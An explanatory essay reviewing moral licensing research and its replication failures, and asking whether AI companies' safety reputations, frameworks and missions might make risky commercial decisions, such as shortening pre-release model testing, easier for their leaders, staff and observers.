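# Moral licensing and safety credentials at AI companies

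## Moral licensing and safety credentials: the basic ideas

Moral licensing is the hypothesis in social psychology that people become more willing to do something self-serving or wrong after doing something good. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, give the example of someone who spends a day volunteering and then drops litter. Experiments on the idea go back to 2001, when the psychologists Monin and Miller asked participants to make hiring decisions. Those who picked a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a White applicant for another, as Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) recount in *Moral Licensing*. Hundreds of papers followed, but many recent attempts to repeat their findings have failed, so the effect itself is in dispute.

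Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have warned for years about the dangers of their own products. Suppose one of them, known for caution, makes a choice that serves its commercial interest, such as releasing a powerful new model, raising billions from investors, or lobbying against a rule that would reduce its sales. Does its reputation for caution make the choice feel easier to the people who make it?

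Nobody appears to have published a study that measures moral licensing inside an AI company. The available evidence concerns students, online participants, employees, managers and charities, so applying it to AI companies requires a further inference.

### Worse than what?

In a typical licensing experiment, people do two tasks in a row. Some start with a morally good task, such as recalling a time they helped someone, and the others start with a neutral one. Everyone then does the same second task, in which they can behave well or badly. The neutral group is the baseline. Donnelly and colleagues adopt a definition under which licensing has occurred only if the good first act leads to "less positive target behavior than a neutral baseline condition". Moral consistency is the opposite pattern, in which people who start with a good act then behave better than the neutral group.

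In a made-up example, each participant gets $10 and can donate any part of it. The neutral group donates $5.00 on average. If the group that began with a good deed donates $4.38 on average, that is licensing, and if it donates $5.62, that is consistency. If it donates $5.00, the good deed has had no effect on average giving, even though many people in the group kept most of their money after doing something kind.

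To compare experiments that measure different things (dollars, lies, hiring choices), researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average. The result is called an effect size, written *d* or, with a small correction for small samples, *g*. If the standard deviation is $2, the 62-cent gap becomes an effect size of 0.62 / 2 = 0.31. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015), which pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants, also found an average effect size of 0.31.

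An effect of 0.31 is modest. If donations follow a bell curve, about 38% of the good-deed group still give more than the neutral group's average, compared with 50% of the neutral group, so nobody could spot licensing by watching one person. An experiment needs roughly 330 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this size, but the pooled studies had about 81 each. Blanken and colleagues concluded that licensing research needed many more participants.

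The baseline has to be neutral because recalling a shameful act can push people to make amends, which psychologists call moral cleansing. Some experiments compared people who wrote about helping others with people who wrote about hurting others. Suppose moral cleansing raises the second group's donations from $5.00 to $6.00, while the good-deed group still gives $5.00. A careless reader would see the one-dollar gap and report licensing, even though the good deed changed nothing.

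A company's history has no control group, so a reckless act after a period of care isn't enough to show licensing. To show it, one would have to know what the same people would have done, with the same money at stake and the same rivals, if they had had no record of care to look back on. They might have done the same thing, or something worse. The early caution may have been easy because the company had little to sell at the time. Reporters may also write more about a lapse at a careful company than about the same lapse at a careless one, which would make the sequence seem more common than it is.

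Picking a different later act can even reverse the conclusion. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused terms that would have let the US government use them for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That November, Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest offering on record. Someone who looks only at the refusal will see moral consistency, and someone who looks only at the share sale may see licensing, but neither has a baseline for comparison.

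The share sale also raises the question of whether the second act was bad at all. Experimenters choose a second task with a better and a worse option, but even they don't always make the difference clear. Rotella and colleagues graded the outcomes in their pool of experiments on a four-point scale from clear to ambiguous. Cheating for a higher payoff was at the clear end, and hiring a White candidate over an equally qualified Black one was at the ambiguous end. Most big decisions at an AI company are closer to the ambiguous end. Its leaders can argue that a careful developer at the front of the field is safer than a careless one, and they may be right, since a decision can serve the company's interest without being wrong. A fair test would need a standard fixed in advance, such as whether the company ran the safety tests it had promised before a release.

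### Three forms of safety credential

A safety credential is anything that marks an AI company or its people as careful about risk. It can be a reputation, a published safety framework or a founding mission, and Anthropic has all three.

Outsiders recognize Anthropic's reputation for safety. An investment analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that safety is "central to its brand". Critics acknowledge the reputation but deny that the company deserves it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

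A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has revised it since.

Anthropic's mission has legal form because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of its stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company's 2021 incorporation papers, quoted by Willison (2026), had similar wording about responsible development. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also became a public benefit corporation in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024)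 note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Rotella and colleagues included studies in which participants performed a good act, recalled one or only said that they intended one. A company's reputation for safety rests at least partly on things it has done. A framework or a mission is closer to a stated intention, and a company can get credit for it before having to give anything up to follow it.

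The word "credential" also has a narrower use in psychology. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* explains that moral credits work like a bank balance that later bad deeds draw down, while moral credentials make a later act no longer seem bad. A safety credential could work in either way, or in neither.

Safety credentials also have commercial value. Delaney and colleagues expect a company with a better reputation for safe development to attract customers and talented staff more easily. This complicates the comparison with volunteering or giving to charity, because a company may adopt a safety framework partly out of the self-interest that the framework is supposed to restrain.

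### The commercial pressure

Moral licensing requires a temptation, and AI companies face a large one in the financial pressure of paying for computing power. Training and running the most capable models takes enormous amounts of it, which companies reserve years ahead. Anthropic's amended filing listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, with an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The listed commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate of about $17 billion a quarter. Growth had also slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

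In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's underlying business profitable and put the company's funds on hand in October at $131 billion out of $141 billion raised. But its commitments were nearly seven times that sum, so the company has to keep growing or keep raising money. The November share sale brought in $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It also made Anthropic the first major AI lab to go public (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), so the company now answers to public stockholders.

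Competition has the same effect. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it has AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, and it will not slow down the most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too. The filing also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Commercial pressure on this scale is the main alternative to any licensing explanation. A company with these expenses and competitors has ample reason to release quickly, whether or not anyone there feels morally entitled to. Delaney and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes grew, and their reasoning did not rely on licensing. To show that a safety credential matters, a study would have to find that people with the credential give in to the pressure more readily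 than people who face the same pressure without it.

### Four versions of the claim

People who say a safety record gives an AI company licence can mean different things, depending on whose behaviour or judgment they think the record changes.

A claim of moral licensing at an AI company may be about its leaders. Executives who have warned about AI for years might feel less unease about a risky release than executives with no such history. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes a commentary that comes close to this claim. According to the commentary, Anthropic sincerely believes that it alone is worried enough about superintelligence, and that belief "excuses decision after decision". This is an outsider's opinion about what other people think. Experiments on individuals bear on the claim more directly because they can include a neutral baseline. The most relevant are those that use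 managers and realistic business decisions. Interviews and public statements can show which reasons leaders give and whether they cite their own record when they defend a choice, but not whether they would have chosen differently without that record.

The claim may also be about staff. Most employees of an AI company did not found it or write its safety framework. If the company's record licenses them, they are drawing on the good acts of their group or employer, an effect researchers call vicarious licensing. Rotella and colleagues excluded studies of this effect from their analysis because, in theory, other people's good acts should not change a participant's own self-image or reputation. Their figures therefore do not cover it. In the useful experiments here, researchers tell only some workers that their employer does good, then compare how honestly the two groups work. Researchers could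 run a version inside an AI company by having half the staff read about its safety record and half about its office move, then asking everyone to judge the same borderline release.

The company's collective decisions are harder to study. A release results from meetings, budgets and deadlines, so a careful company can behave worse than usual even if no one involved feels licensed to. For example, board members might approve a model because a safety framework exists, each assuming that someone else has applied it. The credential may also have no effect on the decision. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes "ethics-washing", in which a company's principles serve its reputation while product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships determine what it does. Licensing and ethics-washing would look much alike from outside. Researchers cannot assign companies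 a history of good deeds, so the best evidence comes from comparing firms that did good with similar firms that did not, using records of many firms over many years. Such firms usually differ in other ways too, and there are only a handful of leading AI companies to compare.

Finally, the credential may make customers, investors, journalists and other outsiders such as regulators more lenient when they judge the company. Psychologists call this observer-licensing. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* reviews research which found that people condemn a hit-and-run driver less if they know the driver had helped the homeless, and that subordinates put up with more abuse from a supervisor who has behaved morally before. Researchers could test this on AI companies by describing the same questionable release to two groups, attributing it to a company with a safety record for one group and to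 an unknown company for the other, and comparing the groups' verdicts. The results might contradict the hypothesis. The Morningstar analyst, for example, treats Anthropic's brand as a reason to ask more of it, and wants investors to look in its filing for material safety incidents and details of its testing and monitoring. If outsiders are more lenient, a company could get away with more even if its record didn't affect the consciences of its leaders and staff.

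## How a good record could make a self-serving choice easier

Psychologists have several explanations for how a good record might make a self-serving choice easier, many of which grew out of experiments with students. This part gives the results as the original researchers reported them, and the next part covers failed attempts to repeat them. The designs still matter because each explanation predicts something different about a company's leaders, staff and critics.

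### The hiring experiments of 2001

Someone who prefers a man for a job may keep quiet about it for fear that the preference is sexist or will look sexist. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Monin and Miller suspected that this fear would shrink if the person had just given some proof of being unprejudiced.

In an anonymous survey of 202 Princeton undergraduates, one group judged whether five statements such as "Most women are not really smart" were right or wrong. Another group judged the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which made them harder to reject. The "most" group rejected 4.15 of the five on average and the "some" group only 2.49. The remaining students did not judge the statements and served as a baseline. Everyone then imagined running a small cement company and hiring someone to bargain with foremen and building contractors. They rated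 whether the job suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favored men.

The "most" group averaged 4.8, against 4.5 for the baseline group and 4.3 for the "some" group. The whole difference came from the men, who averaged 5.1 after rejecting the blatant statements and 4.6 in the baseline group. Women averaged about 4.4 in every group. Monin and Miller hadn't expected this, and suggested that the statements had insulted the women. To check whether merely reading sexist remarks had made the men more sexist, they had 39 other men rate how ambiguous the statements were without judging them right or wrong. The blatant wording did not raise these men's preference for a man.

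Their next experiment replaced the statements with a hiring decision. Each of 132 students chose among five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the strongest, with an economics degree from a prestigious college and the highest grades. This applicant's photograph showed a White woman or a Black man to some students and a White man to the others. The other four applicants were all White men. The students then answered either the cement-company question or a similar one about a police chief who must hire an officer for a force with racist members. Students who could have picked the woman or the Black applicant leaned further towards a man or a White officer, averaging 4.8 against 4.4 for the other students. When Monin and Miller excluded the 22 students who had not chosen the strongest applicant, the averages were 4.9 and 4.3. This time female and male students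 responded alike.

A gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale is small, and the average answer stayed close to "no difference". The later act was not clearly wrong either, since a student could sincerely think that a hostile police force would be hard on a Black recruit. The good act required no sacrifice, because choosing the strongest applicant was in the student's own interest as an employer. Monin and Miller remarked that people treated "a molehill's worth of goodwill" as if it proved a mountain of virtue. A published safety framework could be a similarly easy first act if it commits a company only to tests that it would have run anyway.

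People might also like to even things out, and choose a man for one job because they chose a woman for another. Monin and Miller doubted this, partly because students in the survey who wanted balance could have accepted some of the sexist statements and rejected others. The possibility matters more for companies, because one that works on safety one quarter and sales the next may be dividing its effort between two goals, without anyone feeling that the safety work entitles them to anything.

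In Monin and Miller's view, a credential makes people who already lean toward favoring a man more comfortable saying so, but it doesn't create that preference. Similarly, at an AI company, money and competition would create the temptation, and the safety record would only weaken people's reluctance to act on it. The record could not affect a manager who had no qualms to begin with.

### Credits and credentials

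Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010) argued in *Moral Self-Licensing* that licensing, which early researchers often treated as one process, could be two, one based on moral credits and the other on moral credentials. People know that what they are about to do is bad only when they rely on credits. In Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad*, the psychologist Daniel Effron described the reasoning behind credentials as "my behavior is more likely to be good than bad".

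The idea of credentials came from the hiring experiments. The idea of credits goes back to Nisan's 1991 work on moral balance, and it fits best when the good and bad deeds are unrelated. In an experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, Mazar and Zhong had people choose products from a display of either mostly environmentally friendly goods or mostly conventional ones. Those who chose from the green display were more likely to later lie for money and take more cash than they had won. People who only looked at the green display did not behave this way. Choosing green products doesn't make taking extra cash look honest, so credentials explain the result poorly, whereas a feeling of having earned some leeway would explain it well.

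Suppose an AI lab has said publicly that it tests every new model for eight weeks before release. A rival announces a launch date, and the lab can launch first only by cutting the tests to five weeks. Suppose also that 100 managers with no safety record to look back on face this choice, and 50 approve the cut. Licensing would mean that more than 50 out of 100 otherwise similar managers with a good safety record approve it, say 60.

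If moral credits produced the ten extra approvals, both groups of managers would rate the cut as equally wrong, but those with a record would feel they had earned an exception. If moral credentials produced them, the managers with a record would rate the cut as less wrong, because they would reason that people as careful as themselves wouldn't settle for five weeks unless that were enough. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking the managers how wrong the cut is, separately from whether they would approve it.

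The next deadline would also help distinguish credits from credentials. Credits get used up, so managers who had used theirs on this launch should feel worse about themselves and be less willing to cut the tests again. Credentials last as long as each cut has an innocent explanation, so the tests could shrink to four weeks and then to three. Merritt and colleagues proposed both of these checks in 2010 and said that no published study had yet tried them. They expected credentials to work mainly when the good and doubtful acts are in the same area of life, and credits when they aren't. A safety record would then act as a credential for a decision about testing, and as a source of credits for something unrelated, such as driving a hard bargain with a supplier.

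Credentials look like the greater danger for a safety decision, because nothing in the process prompts people to stop. They also rest on an inference that suits hiring better than testing. In Monin and Miller's experiments, the doubt was about a person's motives, and a history of fair choices is some evidence of those. But whether five weeks of tests will catch a dangerous fault depends on the tests. A manager can be sincere about safety and still release a model with a fault that the last three weeks would have exposed.

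Some of the ten extra approvals might have causes unrelated to moral feelings. The lab's past safety work may have produced faster tests or a more predictable model, and its managers may shorten the schedule because they now learn more each week. That would be risk compensation, or taking more risk because a safeguard has made each step safer. It could also be a mistake, but reminding managers that they are less virtuous than they think would not correct it.

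Some licensed choices are reasonable. Merritt and colleagues point out that people sometimes have to make unpleasant but necessary trade-offs, as when the owner of a failing business must lay off some workers to save the rest, and that fear of seeming heartless can keep them from acting. If five weeks of testing were enough, a manager at a lab with no safety record might still insist on eight to avoid looking reckless. A manager with a good safety record could say openly that five weeks was enough.

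### Self-image and reputation

Credits and credentials are two explanations of what a good record does, but researchers also disagree about who has to know of it. In the self-image account, people give themselves more latitude because they have proved their goodness to themselves, while in the reputation account they do so because others have seen them do good. Either account is compatible with both credits and credentials.

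Monin and Miller tried to separate the two accounts in a third experiment, with 30 students. Some chose the standout Black applicant and then answered the police question for the same experimenter. Others chose the Black applicant for one experimenter and then answered the police question for a second, who they believed would never learn about their earlier choice. If only reputation mattered, that choice should not have affected their answers to the second experimenter.

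A good deed seemed to help just as much when the audience didn't know about it. Students who faced a second experimenter, unaware of the good deed, averaged 4.8 in favor of a White officer. Those who faced the same experimenter throughout averaged 4.9, and students who had seen only White applicants averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. But their statistics imply that only nine students were in the two-experimenter group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two audiences.

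Merritt and colleagues summarize a study by Khan and Dhar that offers more direct evidence for the role of self-image. People who first imagined doing something altruistic were more likely to choose a luxury, such as designer jeans, over a necessity, such as a vacuum cleaner. They also rated themselves higher on statements such as "I am compassionate", and these higher ratings statistically accounted for the difference in their choices. Buying jeans is only mildly self-indulgent, though, and the pattern might not extend to decisions that put other people at risk.

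Privacy doesn't fully distinguish the accounts either. Merritt and colleagues note that people who are alone can still imagine what others would think if they found out. A lab manager who approves a cut in a closed meeting may be imagining the news coverage and how the company's reputation would soften it.

For the invented lab, the self-image account predicts that 60 managers would approve the cut even if nobody outside the room could ever learn of it. The reputation account predicts a rise above 50 only if those who will learn of the cut also know the lab's history, so approvals should fall back to 50 if the decision had to go before a reviewer from abroad who had never heard of the lab. Bringing in such a reviewer would therefore help if reputation drives licensing, but it would do much less if the managers' self-image does.

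### Credit for other people's deeds, for plans and for restraint

In all of these experiments, the participants had done the good deed themselves, or at least imagined doing it. Most staff at an AI company would have to feel licensed by what its founders or safety team had done.

Kouchaki's *Vicarious Moral Licensing* (2011) reported five studies in which people borrowed credentials from their group. They were more willing to express prejudiced attitudes when other members had behaved in an unprejudiced way in the past. Work by Bradley-Geist and others, listed by Donnelly and colleagues, described a similar effect when a close friend had picked a minority candidate. Meijers and colleagues (2018) studied environmentally friendly behavior and concluded that their studies, taken together, supported borrowed licensing. They found no matching tendency to make amends for other people's bad behavior.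 If that asymmetry held inside companies, staff would take credit for a colleague's caution without feeling obliged to make up for a colleague's lapse.

On this view, an engineer who joined the hypothetical lab last month, after years at an advertising firm, would approve the shorter tests more readily than she would have at her old job. She has no safety record of her own, so her extra willingness would have to come from the lab's record. The effect should be weaker if she thinks of herself as a contractor than if she already sees herself as part of the lab.

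People may gain a moral credential from a good deed they only expect to do. Cascio and Plant's *Prospective moral licensing* (2015) reports four studies in which some participants expected to do something good later, such as taking part in a fundraiser or donating blood. Two of the studies measured racially biased decisions and two measured racial attitudes. According to Babu's *How we use good deeds to justify immoral behaviour* (2018), people who expected to do good were more likely to choose a White candidate over a Black one for a job. Cascio and Plant wrote that people "gain moral credits for actions they anticipate doing" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today*).

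According to Merritt and colleagues, Tanner and Carlson found that stating an ideal can have a similar effect. They asked some people how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world, and then how likely they were to do so in reality. These people gave much lower real-world estimates than people who were asked only the realistic question, but their ideal-world estimates were no higher than the other group's realistic ones. People seem to describe their ideal selves when asked what they will do, unless they have already described the ideal separately. The lower estimates could well have been more accurate, so the result may be partly about honesty.

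Planned credentials are especially relevant to safety frameworks, which are largely promises. Suppose the invented lab announces twelve weeks of testing for next year's model on the same day that it considers five weeks for this one. If Cascio and Plant are right, the announcement makes the cut feel more acceptable before anyone has run an extra test. Next year the managers could make another promise. Khan and Dhar saw this on a small scale when they offered people a free film rental. Those who expected to choose again a week later were more likely to take a lowbrow film now, presumably meaning to pick a serious one next time.

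Credit can also come from bad things a person didn't do. In *Inventing racist roads not taken*, Effron, Miller and Monin (2012) reported six experiments with White participants. When participants could point to a racist option they had passed up, they felt they had more evidence of their own virtue. They then showed less racial sensitivity and were more likely to favor Whites over Blacks in questions about jobs and money. In one task, participants could accuse a Black suspect who was clearly innocent. Nobody did, and although this showed only that they wouldn't do something outrageous, they still felt freer to express views that could seem prejudiced.

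The remaining experiments suggest that people inflate this kind of credit when they need it. Effron and colleagues made some participants feel insecure about whether they were racist, then asked them to recall an earlier task. The insecure participants overestimated how many Black people they had seen in it and remembered particular faces as more stereotypically Black, which made their past restraint look more impressive. Effron told Medical Xpress (2012) that "inventing racist roads not taken seems to be a strategy" for convincing yourself that you are not prejudiced.

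The effect may be limited to certain people. In his dissertation, *The immoral road not taken*, Effron (2011) reported that passing up a racist option strengthened the preference for hiring Whites among participants whose racial attitudes were already relatively prejudiced. This fits Monin and Miller's view that a license frees people to act on an existing inclination. At the invented lab, the managers already impatient to launch would feel most licensed by remembering how much worse they could have behaved.

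Such managers could remember that they might have released the model with no tests, or with two weeks of tests as a careless competitor might have done. *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency* (Effron, Epstude and Roese, 2024) explains that comparisons like these are convenient because they take only imagination and nobody can rerun history to prove them wrong. People can also compare what happened with something worse that someone else might have done. In one experiment the paper reviews, Americans felt less outraged about US soldiers' abuse of Iraqi prisoners after considering whether Saddam Hussein would have done worse. An AI company that compares itself with a reckless rival is making the same kind of comparison. It may be right about the rival, but the rival's two weeks of testing don't show whether five weeks are enough. Effron and his coauthors recommend that institutions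 deliberately imagine better alternatives as well as worse ones before they decide, which here would mean asking what the full eight weeks might find.

The temptation can also come before the credential, the reverse of the order assumed so far. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) found that participants who expected to turn down a Black job candidate, or to take a test that might reveal racial bias, first made a point of showing racial sensitivity. If companies behave like these participants, the invented lab's managers might publish a new safety pledge because they already know they are going to cut the tests. A timeline would show a pledge followed by a lapse, as licensing predicts, even though the plan to cut the tests had led to the pledge. The pledge could still make the cut easier to go through with, but the lab's public record couldn't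 show whether it did.

### How observers judge someone with a good record

Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, studied how leniently outsiders judge people who do good and then do something doubtful. In one version, participants read about a corporate executive who promoted five White employees and passed over two Black ones. He either claimed to have judged on competence, which left it unclear whether he had discriminated, or suggested that African Americans make poor managers, which made the discrimination blatant. Some participants also read about his earlier good deeds, which concerned either minority recruitment or something unrelated.

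The good record made participants more lenient unless the act was blatant and in the same area as the good deeds. It didn't help then because the executive looked like a hypocrite. In another example, having fought teenage drug use helped to excuse a man's sexual harassment, but having fought sexual harassment did not. When the act was ambiguous and in the same area, participants were lenient because they saw it as less of an offence, as the idea of credentials predicts. When the good deeds were in another area, they agreed that the act was wrong but excused it anyway, as the idea of credits predicts. This fairly directly supports distinguishing credits from credentials, though only in judgments of other people.

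The evidence suggests that a safety credential protects a company best when nobody can tell whether it has done anything wrong. Suppose the invented lab says that new software now runs the same tests in five weeks. Outsiders can't easily check this, and those who know the lab's safety record would be more likely to believe it. But if someone leaked a memo in which managers admitted to skipping tests they considered necessary, that record should give the lab no protection. A record of giving to children's hospitals would then help more.

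Leniency also depends on who is judging. In work by Czopp, discussed in a 2010 review by Merritt and colleagues, a White speaker made a potentially offensive claim about African Americans, with or without first saying "I'm not racist or anything, but". The disclaimer made him seem marginally less racist to White participants and significantly more racist to Black participants. If AI is similar, investors may forgive the shortened tests sooner than people who expect a faulty model to harm them. In another study, Nisan and Horenczyk asked Israeli seventh graders about children who were tempted to do something bad, such as shoplifting. The seventh graders were more permissive towards well-behaved children than towards badly behaved ones, but not significantly more permissive than they were towards children with a mixed record. They may therefore have been treating badly behaved children more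 harshly rather than giving well-behaved children extra leeway.

Observers can discount a good deed if they see an ulterior motive for it. Effron, Epstude and Roese describe an experiment in which people heard about a boy who declined to cheat on a test. They judged him less moral than the average boy, but only if they thought he knew about a hidden camera. Apparently they assumed he would have cheated without the camera. A safety pledge that a company publishes just before a legislative hearing invites the same suspicion.

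Outside the laboratory, *CEO hypocrisy* examines when the press criticizes chief executives for being overpaid, using data on large listed US companies from 1992 to 2007. The study measured overpayment as the gap between actual pay and the pay that a statistical model predicted from the job's demands, risks and required skills. It then compared press coverage across firms with different records of corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning what a company does for society or its stakeholders beyond what the law requires.

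Executives with excessive pay were more likely to get negative coverage if their firms scored high on charitable giving. One proposed explanation is that generosity and pay both concern who gets what, so an executive who gives away the company's money but none of his own looks inconsistent. Good records on employee relations, diversity or the environment tended to work in the executive's favor, as we would expect from the ideas of credits and credentials. This matches the pattern Effron and Monin found with invented executives, and it comes from news coverage of real ones. But firms were not randomly assigned to be charitable, and those that give a great deal may attract more reporters for other reasons.

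Excess pay also fell significantly after bad press in the cases that looked hypocritical, which suggests that a good reputation can discipline executives as well as protect them. This pressure can be strong. At Home Depot, for example, negative articles about Robert Nardelli's pay rose from around four a year to 27 in his last year, and the board dismissed him in 2007 although the company had done well on some financial measures. Similarly, critics could use an AI company's own safety promises against it until it restored the tests.

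### When a good act leads to more good acts

Psychologists have long studied moral consistency, the opposite of licensing. In the foot-in-the-door effect, people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Any theory of licensing therefore has to explain when a good act makes people freer to behave worse and when it commits them to behaving well again. Donnelly and colleagues list several proposed conditions, but warn that the matter is "not well-understood".

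Cost is one factor that affects whether a good act makes a later self-serving choice easier. Gneezy and others reported in 2012 that good acts which cost nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led to consistency. A plausible reason is that people learn more about their own values from a sacrifice than from a gesture. The finding suggests that the invented lab's managers would be more reluctant to cut the tests now if the lab had held back its previous model for six weeks and lost customers as a result, and less reluctant if it had only published a promise to be careful.

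How people think about a good act may also matter. Conway and Peetz found licensing when people thought about concrete or recent good acts, and consistency when they thought about abstract traits or the distant past. A manager who recalls last month's successful safety review would then be more likely to approve the cut than one who thinks about why the lab exists.

Research on goals draws a related distinction between progress and commitment. Students who see an evening of study as a sign that they care about an exam go on to study more, while those who see it as progress towards a good grade feel free to go out. Merritt and colleagues describe a moral parallel that Effron, Cameron and Monin found around the 2008 US election. Democrats were allowed to endorse either Barack Obama or, for comparison, the White Democratic candidate John Kerry, and then divided money between an organization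 serving a White community and one serving a Black community. Among participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice, endorsing Obama led to more money for the White organization. Among those who scored lower, it led to slightly more for the Black one, though this difference was only marginally significant. Merritt and colleagues suggest that endorsing Obama reminded the lower scorers of what they cared about, whereas the higher scorers felt they had already done enough good.

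Effron and Conway (2015) judged licensing most likely when people take a good act as evidence that they aren't immoral, but not as evidence that morality is central to who they are. Labels from other people can encourage someone to see a trait as part of their identity. In a 1975 study, researchers repeatedly told one group of fifth graders that they were tidy and another group that they ought to be. The children who were told they were tidy littered less. Constantly calling an AI company "the careful one" might therefore make its staff more careful.

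Two managers at the invented lab could respond to the same record in opposite ways. One thinks safety is the lab's purpose and votes to keep the eight weeks. The other thinks the lab has dealt with safety by publishing its framework and votes for five. If both kinds of manager were equally common, the total might stay at 50 approvals out of 100, and a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the record had no effect.

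The conditions also conflict when applied to a single credential. A founding mission is abstract and close to people's sense of who they are, which should favor consistency, but stating it requires little sacrifice, which should favor licensing. With so many conditions, either outcome is easy to explain after the fact. Effron told Nautilus that the theory can't predict whether a particular good action will lead to bad behavior. To test it on the invented lab, a researcher would have to commit to a forecast before the rival announced its launch. She might predict that managers who had once given up revenue for a delay would keep more of the eight weeks than managers who had only promised to be careful. If they kept less, she would have to accept that the explanation based on sacrifice was wrong.

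## What happened when the experiments were repeated

Since about 2014, several teams of psychologists have repeated well-known licensing experiments with many more participants. Most found no licensing, and a few found moral consistency instead. The results don't rule out a small effect, or one that appears only when other people are watching.

### Moral words and green shopping

In 2009 Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. Participants copied nine words and used them in a short story about themselves. Some received positive words such as "caring" and "generous", some negative words such as "greedy" and "disloyal", and the rest neutral words such as "book" and "keys".

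In a related experiment, people did the same writing task and then imagined managing a factory. The manufacturers had all agreed to run filters for toxic gases 60% of the time, and each participant chose how long to run their own. Running the filters cost the factory money but benefited society. People who had written with positive words chose to run theirs less. This experiment was among the early ones most similar to a company deciding how much to spend on safety.

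Both experiments had only 14 to 17 people in each group. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* that the positive and neutral groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in each experiment. But with so few people, the true effect could have been anything from slightly below zero to about 1.3 standard deviations.

The team then ran the experiments again, using the original materials. They gave the donation task to 105 Dutch students, the factory task to 150 others, and both tasks to 940 Americans online. The positive-word group did not behave worse than the neutral group in any of the three samples. When they pooled their results with the two original results, the average effect was 0.07, with a plausible range from −0.20 to 0.35.

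The one difference in the online experiment was that people who had written with negative words offered more money than both other groups, an effect called moral cleansing. Without the neutral group, this would have looked like licensing, because people who had written with positive words offered less than those who had used negative ones.

The writing task may partly explain the failures. Between 44% and 56% of the participants in each sample wrote about somebody else or denied having the qualities on their list. The researchers still found no licensing when they looked only at people who had followed the instructions. They concluded that this task was unlikely to produce licensing, but not that the theory was wrong. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that another team used the same task in 2009 and found that people became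 more helpful after writing about their good qualities. Studies using this task have therefore found licensing, consistency and no effect.

Mazar and Zhong's green-shopping experiment, in which people lied and took extra cash after choosing from a display of environmentally friendly goods, has also failed to replicate. In *Green consumption does not make people cheat*, Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová (2019) ran three experiments with 1,274 people in total. One copied the original closely, and the other two tested the same idea with different procedures. Each used a different task in which participants could cheat for money, and green consumption didn't increase cheating in any of them.

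These failed replications weaken the idea of moral credits in particular. Mazar and Zhong's study had been a leading example of a good deed in one area of life licensing a bad deed in another. The claim that a safety record makes an AI company's managers feel freer to mistreat a supplier depends on the same kind of transfer.

Experiments have also failed to find licensing within a single area. In *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain*, Urban, Braun Kohlová and Bahník (2020) tested 1,765 people online. Recalling past environmentally friendly behavior didn't make them less willing to support a green energy policy or to act in environmentally friendly ways in future. Rotella and Barclay (2020), who later helped write the most serious defense of licensing, didn't find it in charitable giving either, in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing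 in an online experiment*. According to Ferguson and colleagues, participants in that experiment donated more after recalling a good deed than after recalling something neutral.

### The hiring experiments again

Monin and Miller's experiments on prejudice started the field, so whether their results can be repeated matters more than it does for most studies. Ebersole (2016) describes Many Labs 3, a project that repeated a set of psychological studies online and at about 20 sites in the United States and Canada. One was Monin and Miller's survey in which students rejected sexist statements and then said whether a job suited a man better.

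Across 3,134 participants, the researchers found an effect in the direction of licensing, but it was much smaller than the original. The credential accounted for about half a percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with about 4% in 2001. Ferguson and colleagues give the effect's size as *d* = 0.15. The effect was statistically significant in only about one in seven of the separate samples.

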